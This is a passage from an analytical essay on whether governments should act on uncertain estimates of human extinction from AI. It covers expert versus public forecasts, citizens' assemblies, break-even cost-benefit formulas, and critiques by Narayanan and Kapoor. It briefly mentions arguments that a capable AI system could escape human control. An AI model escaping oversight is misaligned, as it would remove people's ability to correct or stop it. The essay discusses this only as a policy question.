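By this argument, a government could legitimately act on either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the domain experts' 3% for extinction from AI. But the argument doesn't settle who should choose between them, and that choice matters more for extinction than for the risks Christiansen and Hallsson had in mind. They assume that scientists largely agree, and they let established science rule out beliefs that contradict it. They say experts have no special authority to pick a number within the range that the science leaves open. In their example, the yearly risk of dying from a pesticide is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 1 million.

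For extinction from AI, the middle 90% of the tournament's estimates ran from about 1 in a million to 37%, and most of the public's percentage answers would probably fall within that range. The evidence may permit a narrower range, because some of the specialists may be reasoning badly, but nobody has a test that would identify which ones. Until someone does, Sunstein's principle will rarely justify ignoring a citizen's estimate of extinction risk, because officials can't show that it is a blunder.

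Many liberal philosophers want citizens and politicians to argue only from reasons that everyone can share, such as safety, and not from religion or ideology. Kahan thinks this backfires because each side sincerely believes its own facts are neutral and suspects the other of only pretending to be neutral. He would rather politicians explained how a policy fits each group's values.

An experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports him. Hierarchical individualists were more willing to accept a study warning about climate change if they had first read that the response had to include geoengineering, meaning large technological interventions in the climate. That solution did not threaten free enterprise, so they had less reason to resist the evidence.

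Christiansen and Hallsson accept the finding but warn that politicians can use it to win consent while conceding little. French law once allowed abortion only in an "emergency", which pleased conservatives, but it let each woman declare for herself whether she was in one, so conservatives gained little beyond the word. A law on AI could similarly placate worried voters by naming human extinction in its preamble while requiring nothing of any laboratory.

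### Risks on which the parties differ little

Cultural cognition may not apply to extinction. In the 2026 polls, party differences over AI and human survival were far smaller than the 64-point gap on climate change between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

In 2017, Christiansen and Hallsson listed several risks that caused no cultural conflict in the United States, including artificial sweeteners, radiation from mobile phones and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. On these risks, people with more scientific knowledge agreed with the experts more often, whatever their values, as the theory of bounded rationality predicts. If the risk of extinction is also free of cultural conflict, Kahan's reason for respecting lay beliefs about it as expressions of value is weak, and Sunstein's account of public error fits better.

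However, a small gap between the parties is poor evidence that cultural values don't affect how people see the risk. Kahan's scales measure those values, which can differ within a party. If individualists in both parties dismissed the danger and communitarians in both took it seriously, comparing the parties might show no division. To detect it, pollsters would have to ask about values directly. They could also check whether people who are good with numbers are more culturally divided than everyone else, as they are on other culturally divided risks.

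Researchers might find more cultural cognition among the specialists. Kahan and colleagues argue that their theory explains disagreements between experts too. Many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism, and participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give them for others. Kahan's theory predicts such clusters, although a shared and correct view of how fragile civilisation is would also produce them. Still, a government that discounts the public's beliefs about guns because they follow group lines should be equally suspicious of experts' beliefs about extinction.

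Risks can also become culturally divisive. The vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, became divisive after a series of missteps by its manufacturer. Global warming was not especially divisive in the early 1990s but became so later. Researchers don't know much about why this happens or whether it can be reversed. A government that wants citizens' considered views on engineered pandemics or AI therefore has a reason to ask for them before political parties take sides.

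### A small field with values of its own

In Sunstein's view, experts should supply facts and leave values to the public. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that existential-risk researchers do not separate the two. When they posted a first version in 2021, Cremer and Kemp worked at existential-risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge.

They call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach. Its adherents hope people will use technology to transform themselves into longer-lived, happier beings. They want the future to contain as much total well-being as possible, and they give great moral weight to the effects of today's choices on the distant future.

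These values became part of the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a fair and peaceful society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Ord's definition refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential but does not specify what that potential is, so anyone who estimates the chance of losing it first has to decide what would count as a loss.

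Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and the question of what a good future would be. Separating these questions would also help the public, because journalists repeatedly report Ord's 1 in 6 estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

They doubt that many people share the field's outlook. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 members who replied were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The field is concentrated around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and a few very rich donors pay for much of it.

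The outlook affects which precautions look reasonable. Someone who thinks humanity must reach technological maturity will regard a permanent halt to a dangerous technology as a disaster in itself, while others may regard it as the obvious precaution. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord ranks AI as the greatest danger but recommends making it safe through research rather than delaying or stopping it. Bostrom has argued that some future inventions might be controllable only through constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps using wearable "freedom tags" with cameras and microphones.

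Cremer and Kemp also fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. The threat of sudden nuclear war helped give US presidents the power to launch nuclear weapons alone. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. A government may use more powers because a disaster is going badly, so the correlation is only weak evidence that the powers caused deaths.

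They propose instead to put the field's recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. They argue that the future of humanity belongs to everyone, that diverse groups make better judgments, and that democracies tend to block extreme measures.

The argument about diversity has some merit, because people whose errors differ from the specialists' can improve a combined estimate. But Cremer and Kemp go further, citing research in which diverse groups solved problems better than groups of individually more accurate members. With many problems, a member who finds the right answer can demonstrate to the others that it is right, but nobody can do this for an estimate of the probability of extinction.

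Their evidence that democracies prevent disasters has a similar weakness. They note that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But famines, unlike extinction, recur and leave victims' relatives alive to vote.

Some of the sharpest replies to the paper appeared below *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer's post announcing it to effective altruists. One commenter thought the paper attacked too many targets and often made assertions where it needed arguments. Another objected to its suggestion that a future without industry need not be abhorrent. He cited a 48.6% infant and child death rate in such a society, which hardly anyone would find acceptable, whatever their values. Other readers answered that stopping one technology, such as human-level AI, is very different from opposing all progress.

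Cremer wrote that senior researchers had tried to prevent publication because they feared offending donors. Several funders replied that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to pay for more of it. If researchers hold back, with or without good reason, the field will look more unanimous in print than it is.

The most serious objection in the thread is that the paper doesn't mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. If most of the people who stand to lose from extinction haven't been born, today's voters are a small and unrepresentative group too. Cremer and Kemp expect voters to reject catastrophic risks out of self-interest, but that protects future people only while their interests match those of today's voters. An 80-year-old might reasonably prefer a fast cure for dementia to a safer 22nd century. This is a problem for democracy, but it doesn't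 support rule by specialists, because future people didn't choose them either.

### What a probability leaves open

Suppose every expert agreed that a new technology had a 1% chance of ending humanity this century, and that pausing its development for ten years would reduce the chance to 0.5%. A government would still not know whether to order the pause.

People disagree about how much risk is acceptable. An American has roughly a 1% lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, and most Americans drive anyway. But drivers benefit from driving, and a road accident doesn't kill everyone. One citizen might accept a 1% risk of human extinction in return for great benefits, while another might conclude that no company may take that chance with everybody's life, and neither would be making an error that an expert could correct.

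They also disagree about who should bear the harm. A pause might be worst for patients waiting for a drug that the technology would have produced. Going ahead would put people at risk in countries that have no say in the decision and may get few of the benefits. Experts can estimate what each group stands to lose, but they can't calculate how much one group should give up for another.

The largest disagreement is about how much future people count. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save, on average, 40 million of the eight billion people now alive. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheny's low-range estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, even if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, the same reduction would save 50 trillion lives on average. Counting future people therefore multiplies the benefit by about 1.25 million, which is more than the 750,000-fold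 gap between the public's two estimates of extinction risk.

Philosophers disagree about whether to count the billions of people who would never be born as a further loss. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for example, does not, and argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause. A forecaster with a perfect record would have no more authority on this question than anyone else.

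### Asking citizens after they have heard the evidence

According to Christiansen and Hallsson, the only sure way to learn what people would want if they believed the facts is to convince them of the facts and then ask them. A government can't do this with a whole electorate, but it can try with a sample.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Electricity companies in Texas ran eight such polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52% to 84%.

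A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer and ends with recommendations. In 2019, the French government brought together 150 people, drawn by lot to reflect the population, and asked them how France could fairly cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They met over several weekends, heard from experts and produced 149 proposals, including one to create a crime of ecocide for serious damage to the environment. The government had already set the target, so the citizens could concentrate on which sacrifices were fair.

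Cremer and Kemp report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act as they deliberate, and that climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes. This is evidence that the public can take large dangers seriously. It is weaker evidence that the public judges them well, because a one-sided briefing would also raise concern. People who agree to spend several weekends discussing the climate may also care more about it than those who decline.

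Some evidence suggests that deliberation also helps with facts. Christiansen and Hallsson cite three studies in which discussion between people with opposing worldviews brought their factual beliefs closer together. The forecasters in the tournament did not converge in this way, perhaps because their questions had no settled answers, whereas ordinary political disputes often involve facts that someone can look up.

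An assembly on extinction risk would have the same difficulty, because its organisers couldn't simply give members the facts. They could ask conditional questions instead. Members might hear one specialist defend a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI, another defend 3%, and a third explain why no number is justified. Organisers would then ask which measures members would support if the chance were 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The answers would be useful whichever specialist was right, and they would depend much less on members' own guesses about the probability. A commissioner for future generations, of the kind Nathan and Hyams describe, could give evidence on behalf of people not yet born.

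The organisers would still have a lot of influence, because they would choose the witnesses and write the questions. If most of the available witnesses came from the same few research centres, Cremer and Kemp's complaint about the field would apply to the assembly too. The government would also decide what to do with the answers. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French assembly's proposals unfiltered, but he rejected three of them, and the law that followed weakened others, including the proposed crime of ecocide.

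## From uncertain estimates to policy decisions

A government can act sensibly on a risk without knowing its exact probability. For any policy, it only needs to know whether the probability is high enough to justify the cost. Expert and public estimates can differ tenfold and still support the same decision, in which case officials don't need to choose between them.

### The break-even probability

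Suppose a catastrophe has a probability p and would cause a loss worth L dollars. A policy costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk, which lowers the probability from p to p(1 − r). On average, the policy prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth having if prL is greater than C. The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two are equal:

p* = C/(rL)

Suppose a policy against human extinction from AI costs $100 billion. US agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million. If we count only the 340 million people in the United States, L is $3.4 quadrillion, nearly 120 times the country's annual output. Nobody could pay that sum, which comes from applying the value people put on small risks to the death of everyone at once.

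p* is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,400, if the policy cuts the risk by a tenth, and about 2.9% if it cuts the risk by only a thousandth. The table shows the average benefit of each version of the policy according to the 2022 estimates of extinction from AI by 2100.

| Whose estimate | Probability | Benefit if the policy cuts the risk by a tenth | Benefit if it cuts the risk by a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
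| Domain experts | 3% | $10.2 trillion | $102 billion |
| Public, in percentages | 2% | $6.8 trillion | $68 billion |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $1.3 trillion | $13 billion |
| Public, as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | $11 million | $113,000 |

At all three percentages, the more effective version's benefits far exceed its costs. The less effective version's benefits exceed its costs only at the experts' 3%, and by just $2 billion. Someone who accepted the estimate of 1 in 30 million would reject the policy even if it removed the whole risk, because that would be worth only $113 million.

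The choice between two estimates therefore matters only when p* falls between them. To be worth its cost, this policy must remove at least 0.1% of the risk according to the experts' estimates, 0.15% according to the public's and 0.8% according to the superforecasters'. The highest of these thresholds is about eight times the lowest, a small gap compared with the hundredfold difference between the two versions of the policy. Officials arguing about whose estimate to use might learn more by asking how well the policy would work, which surveys about the chance of extinction don't measure.

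### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula gives a death in 50 years the same weight as a death today. Government analysts usually discount future benefits, and US agencies have used annual rates between 2% and 7%. If extinction would come in 50 years, a 3% rate raises the p* of the more effective version from 0.03% to 0.13%, and a 7% rate raises it to 0.87%. At 7%, the superforecasters' estimate no longer supports the policy, so the discount rate can matter as much as the choice of forecaster.

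The formula also leaves out side effects. A rule that delays a useful medicine does harm that doesn't appear in the budget, and a badly designed rule could increase the risk. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that the policy cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. On average, the policy then cuts the risk by only 2%, and p* rises to 0.15%.

Counting only present citizens, by contrast, raises p*. If the United States gave equal weight to all eight billion people alive, p* would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

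Finally, p has to be the risk without the policy, but published forecasts may already account for policies that forecasters expect. A reader commenting on an article by the writer Richard Hanania points out that some optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict AI. If superforecasters say 0.38% because they expect regulation to remove nine-tenths of the danger, the risk without regulation is 3.8%, and citing their low number as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. Ord's 1 in 6 may also understate the risk without the policy, because he assumes that humanity responds to the dangers.

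This baseline is hard to define for AI. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* compared it with asteroids, where analysts can ask what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so nobody can say exactly what "no safety work" would look like. Forecasters could avoid some of the confusion by giving one estimate with a named policy and one without it. The difference between them would also give r.

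### The case for spending more without counting future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this premise to justify preventing catastrophes. They apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that kill at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the 10% of humanity used in the forecasting tournament.

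One calculation starts from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together they imply a risk of about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years would be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then list measures the US government could take, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They project that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and think they would cut the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.

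| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the ten-year risk | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of preventing one death | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit divided by a cost of $400 billion | 1.6 | 20 |

Changing only the first assumption, to a cut of 0.5 points, gives a ratio above 5. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so even the cautious version is worth $517 billion to them.

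This result depends partly on Ord's risk estimate. If the measures always remove the same share of the risk, the cautious version breaks even at a risk of about 1.1% per decade, and the more generous version at about 0.09%. Spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' estimates come to 0.13% per decade for extinction and 1.2% for the death of a tenth of humanity. The risk of five billion deaths should lie between these two figures, so by these estimates the programme would probably be worth its cost under the generous version but not under the cautious one.

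The weakest number is the estimated reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but they don't measure the reduction. Combining everything in one programme also makes it hard to see which parts are worth funding. By their accounting, more than 90% of the cost is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI.

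The pandemic part of Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, so someone who considers every estimate of human extinction worthless could still accept it. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures cost. Pandemics as bad as Covid happen about once a century, so the measures would only have to prevent one in five to achieve that reduction.

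### Why they stop short of longtermism

Longtermists are particularly concerned with making humanity's distant future go well, and many of them hold that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. If the formula includes Matheny's 10¹⁶ future people and values each life at $10 million, a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth a year of American output even if the risk were only 1 in 340 million. Even the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would easily justify spending that much.

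If a government strictly followed the longtermist argument, almost any estimate of existential risk would justify almost any sacrifice, so the disagreement between experts and the public would no longer matter. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots". Such a government might pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these policies. Citizens would vote it out, and Shulman and Thornley also see a moral objection to imposing policies that most people reject.

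They argue that adopting only the measures that pass ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give up little safety, because the best measures pass and each additional measure tends to achieve less than the one before. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Whichever measure comes first reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then reduces it by 0.25.

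Citizens may also care about future people without being longtermists. Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay to help them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley want them to commit to not pushing governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

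This compromise is attractive, but it depends on the cheap measures being effective. If safety research does little and only a long, expensive delay would make AI much safer, ordinary cost-benefit analysis and longtermism could lead to very different policies.

### How much is too much?

Economists have calculated even larger sums for AI alone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

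Money may not buy that much safety, so Jones models spending with diminishing returns. In the main version, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones varies the assumptions at random ten million times, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs.

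The runs with no spending had a low risk, ineffective measures or both. With the other main assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of around 0.3% for the decade, and at 0.1% even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Spread evenly up to 2100, the domain experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which is above the threshold, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05%, which is below it. In this model, whether a government should spend a great deal or nothing can therefore depend on whose forecast it uses. People who expect very capable AI soon would object to spreading the risk evenly, since they think more of it falls in the next ten years.

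*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similarly large figure from a lower estimate of the risk. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if the risk is as low as that given by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who thinks fears of extinction are overblown. But no available policy would remove the risk completely.

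Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares such calculations with what governments do. Asteroids are a useful comparison because they too could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects the whole world. Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion to cut the ten-year chance of a devastating impact on its population by 0.0012 percentage points. This implies about $0.75 million per American life, a thirteenth of the usual figure. At that value, the p* of the $100 billion policy rises from 0.03% to 0.39%, just above the superforecasters' estimate.

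Chevalier offers two explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may care a lot but be unable to judge small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. The second seems more likely to me, since 60% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA. If so, a government that used past spending to measure what people value would repeat the neglect it was trying to correct. Chevalier adds that voters would find it even harder to judge spending on AI, where the probability itself is in dispute, and that each country has a reason to let others pay.

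### The case against using the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is an objection to every calculation above that puts a number on extinction from AI. It argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that each fails for this risk.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. Car insurers can use data from thousands of accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%. For existential risk from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

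The second method is deduction from a reliable theory. Asteroid researchers can use both methods. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide. Some researchers have tried to predict advanced AI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far less reliable than the asteroid physics, and it can't show whether people would lose control.

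That leaves subjective judgment, and a forecaster's good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust it. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would have no reason to believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million questions under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

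Those numbers overstate the problem, because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions. A researcher could instead ask only about events with a true probability below 1%. After 2,000 such questions, the second forecaster's answers would imply 20 events, but only about ten would have happened. However, this would test skill at forecasting other rare events, not extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must explain burdensome policies to the people affected, because a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would fail this test if its only basis was a 3% risk estimate that the forecasters couldn't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and are less concerned that the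 estimates may be too low.

### Can a government do without a probability?

A government that turns down the $100 billion policy is also making a judgment about risk, even if it has good reasons and never states a probability. If it accepts that the policy would cut the risk by a tenth and uses the usual value of a life, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.03%.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that they expect restrictions on AI to increase existential risk, and asks by how much. The reply argues that numbers make people's views easier to compare than words such as "negligible", and that changes in a forecast are informative in themselves. For example, while commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December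 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

That success doesn't answer the objection about extinction, since the invasion question had a clear outcome within months. A better argument for numbers comes from a mistake in the reply, which describes someone who puts extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk already comes to one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. Nobody could have noticed the contradiction if the person had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead.

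Uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and likely to make things worse, if nobody can forecast such matters. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also do good if the risk is high.

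Even weak trust in the experts can be enough to justify a policy that is cheap or effective. Suppose an official is 99% sure that AI poses no danger of extinction and gives a 1% chance that the domain experts' estimate of 3% is right. The official's overall estimate of the risk is then 0.03%, and they should be roughly indifferent between adopting and rejecting the more effective $100 billion policy. To reject it firmly, they would have to be more than 99% sure that the experts are wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody knows the risk.

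Someone could use the same reasoning to demand money to prepare for an alien landing, so the experts' estimate deserves that 1% only if there is some reason to take it seriously. For AI, there are arguments about how a capable system could escape control, and the people making them include many who build such systems. The main disagreement is whether those arguments justify 1%, 50% or nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey median can't settle it.

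Their principle about freedom is also hard to apply. A ban restricts a company because of a belief the company can reasonably reject. But if the company goes ahead, it exposes other people to a danger because it believes the danger is small, and they can reasonably reject that belief too. The principle is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of policy. Paying for safety research with taxes restricts nobody's research, so it needs less justification than a ban.

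Some legal scholars draw the opposite conclusion from the absence of probabilities. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses John McGinnis, who uses cost-benefit analysis to argue that regulating AI for existential risk would sacrifice extraordinary benefits. The paper replies that even Sunstein makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose likelihood nobody can determine, where he favours a large margin of safety achieved by the least costly means.

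Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* raises a stricter rule from economics for such cases as an alternative to Jones's method. A decision-maker who dislikes unknown odds considers every plausible probability and picks the policy with the best result in the worst case. If the plausible range runs from one in a million to 37%, the government would plan for 37%, and the most alarmed forecaster would effectively set policy. If it is also plausible that a restriction makes the danger worse, the worst case counts against the restriction too. The rule then doesn't clearly favor any policy without further estimates of how much the restriction could increase the danger.

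### Policies that suit a range of estimates

Some policies are worth having whatever the probability of extinction. If a policy also brings ordinary benefits worth B, the break-even probability becomes

p* = (C − B)/(rL)

When B is at least as large as C, the policy is worth its cost even if the risk is zero. Pandemic measures that prevent ordinary outbreaks may be an example. Smaller side benefits can also end a disagreement over whether a policy is worthwhile. The $100 billion policy that cuts the risk by only a thousandth had a p* of 2.9%, which only the domain experts' estimate exceeded. If it also brought $90 billion in other benefits, p* would fall to 0.29%, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would justify the policy too.

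Narayanan and Kapoor base their advice on this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect the division between those who fear superintelligence and those who see AI as an ordinary technology to last, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is wrong. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report accidents, research on risks and more technical expertise in government. They also want to strengthen things AI could weaken, such as the free press.

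Much of this is a form of resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan cite biological attacks as an example. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These steps help whether or not the attacker used AI.

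They set a higher bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. A policy is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of making law. By this standard, an emergency order against releasing a model needs much better evidence than a law that pays hospitals to fix their software. The bar is sensible, but it can't be the only test, because any policy to prevent extinction has to act before anyone has seen the harm.

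Choosing robust policies gets harder as the range of estimates widens. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks what range Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because the range affects how expensive a robust policy can be. A policy can be expensive and still suit everyone whose risk estimate is between 0.38% and 3%. If it also has to satisfy someone whose estimate is 1 in 30 million, its other benefits must nearly justify the expense on their own.

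### Where robust policies run out

Sometimes a measure that protects against one danger makes another worse. If a superintelligent system might escape control, that is a reason to let only a few closely watched organisations build powerful AI. If the main danger is that people misuse AI or that a few companies become too powerful, that is a reason to spread it widely, so that defenders have it too and no single failure affects everyone. Open models help spread AI but could make it impossible to limit who builds it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that a compromise would work. They recommend cautiously promoting competition and open models for now, while preparing to change course. On this question, they therefore side with people who think superintelligence is the lesser danger.

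Robust policies may also be too weak. Suppose the measures everyone accepts would together remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 3%, 2.7% would remain, and a government would have to consider more drastic measures.

In a hypothetical case, a long pause in AI development halves the risk and costs the United States $20 trillion in lost growth, about 70% of a year's output. The break-even probability is then 1.2%, so the pause is worthwhile at the domain experts' estimate of 3% or the public's 2%, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. The arithmetic mean is above the break-even point with or without the public's estimate. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.1% for the two specialist groups alone and 1.3% with the public included, so setting public judgment aside could reverse the decision. However, these estimates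 are too unreliable for a difference of 0.2 percentage points to justify a $20 trillion decision.

When the estimates are that close to the threshold, a government can look for a smaller first step that it can later expand or undo. Lashkari notes that Jones's model includes only one decision, whereas people learn about the danger as the technology develops. A government could now fund ways to detect dangerous capabilities and decide in advance which findings would lead it to order a pause. This works only if the evidence arrives while the options are still open. Although a government can lift a pause after a year, a company can't recall an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
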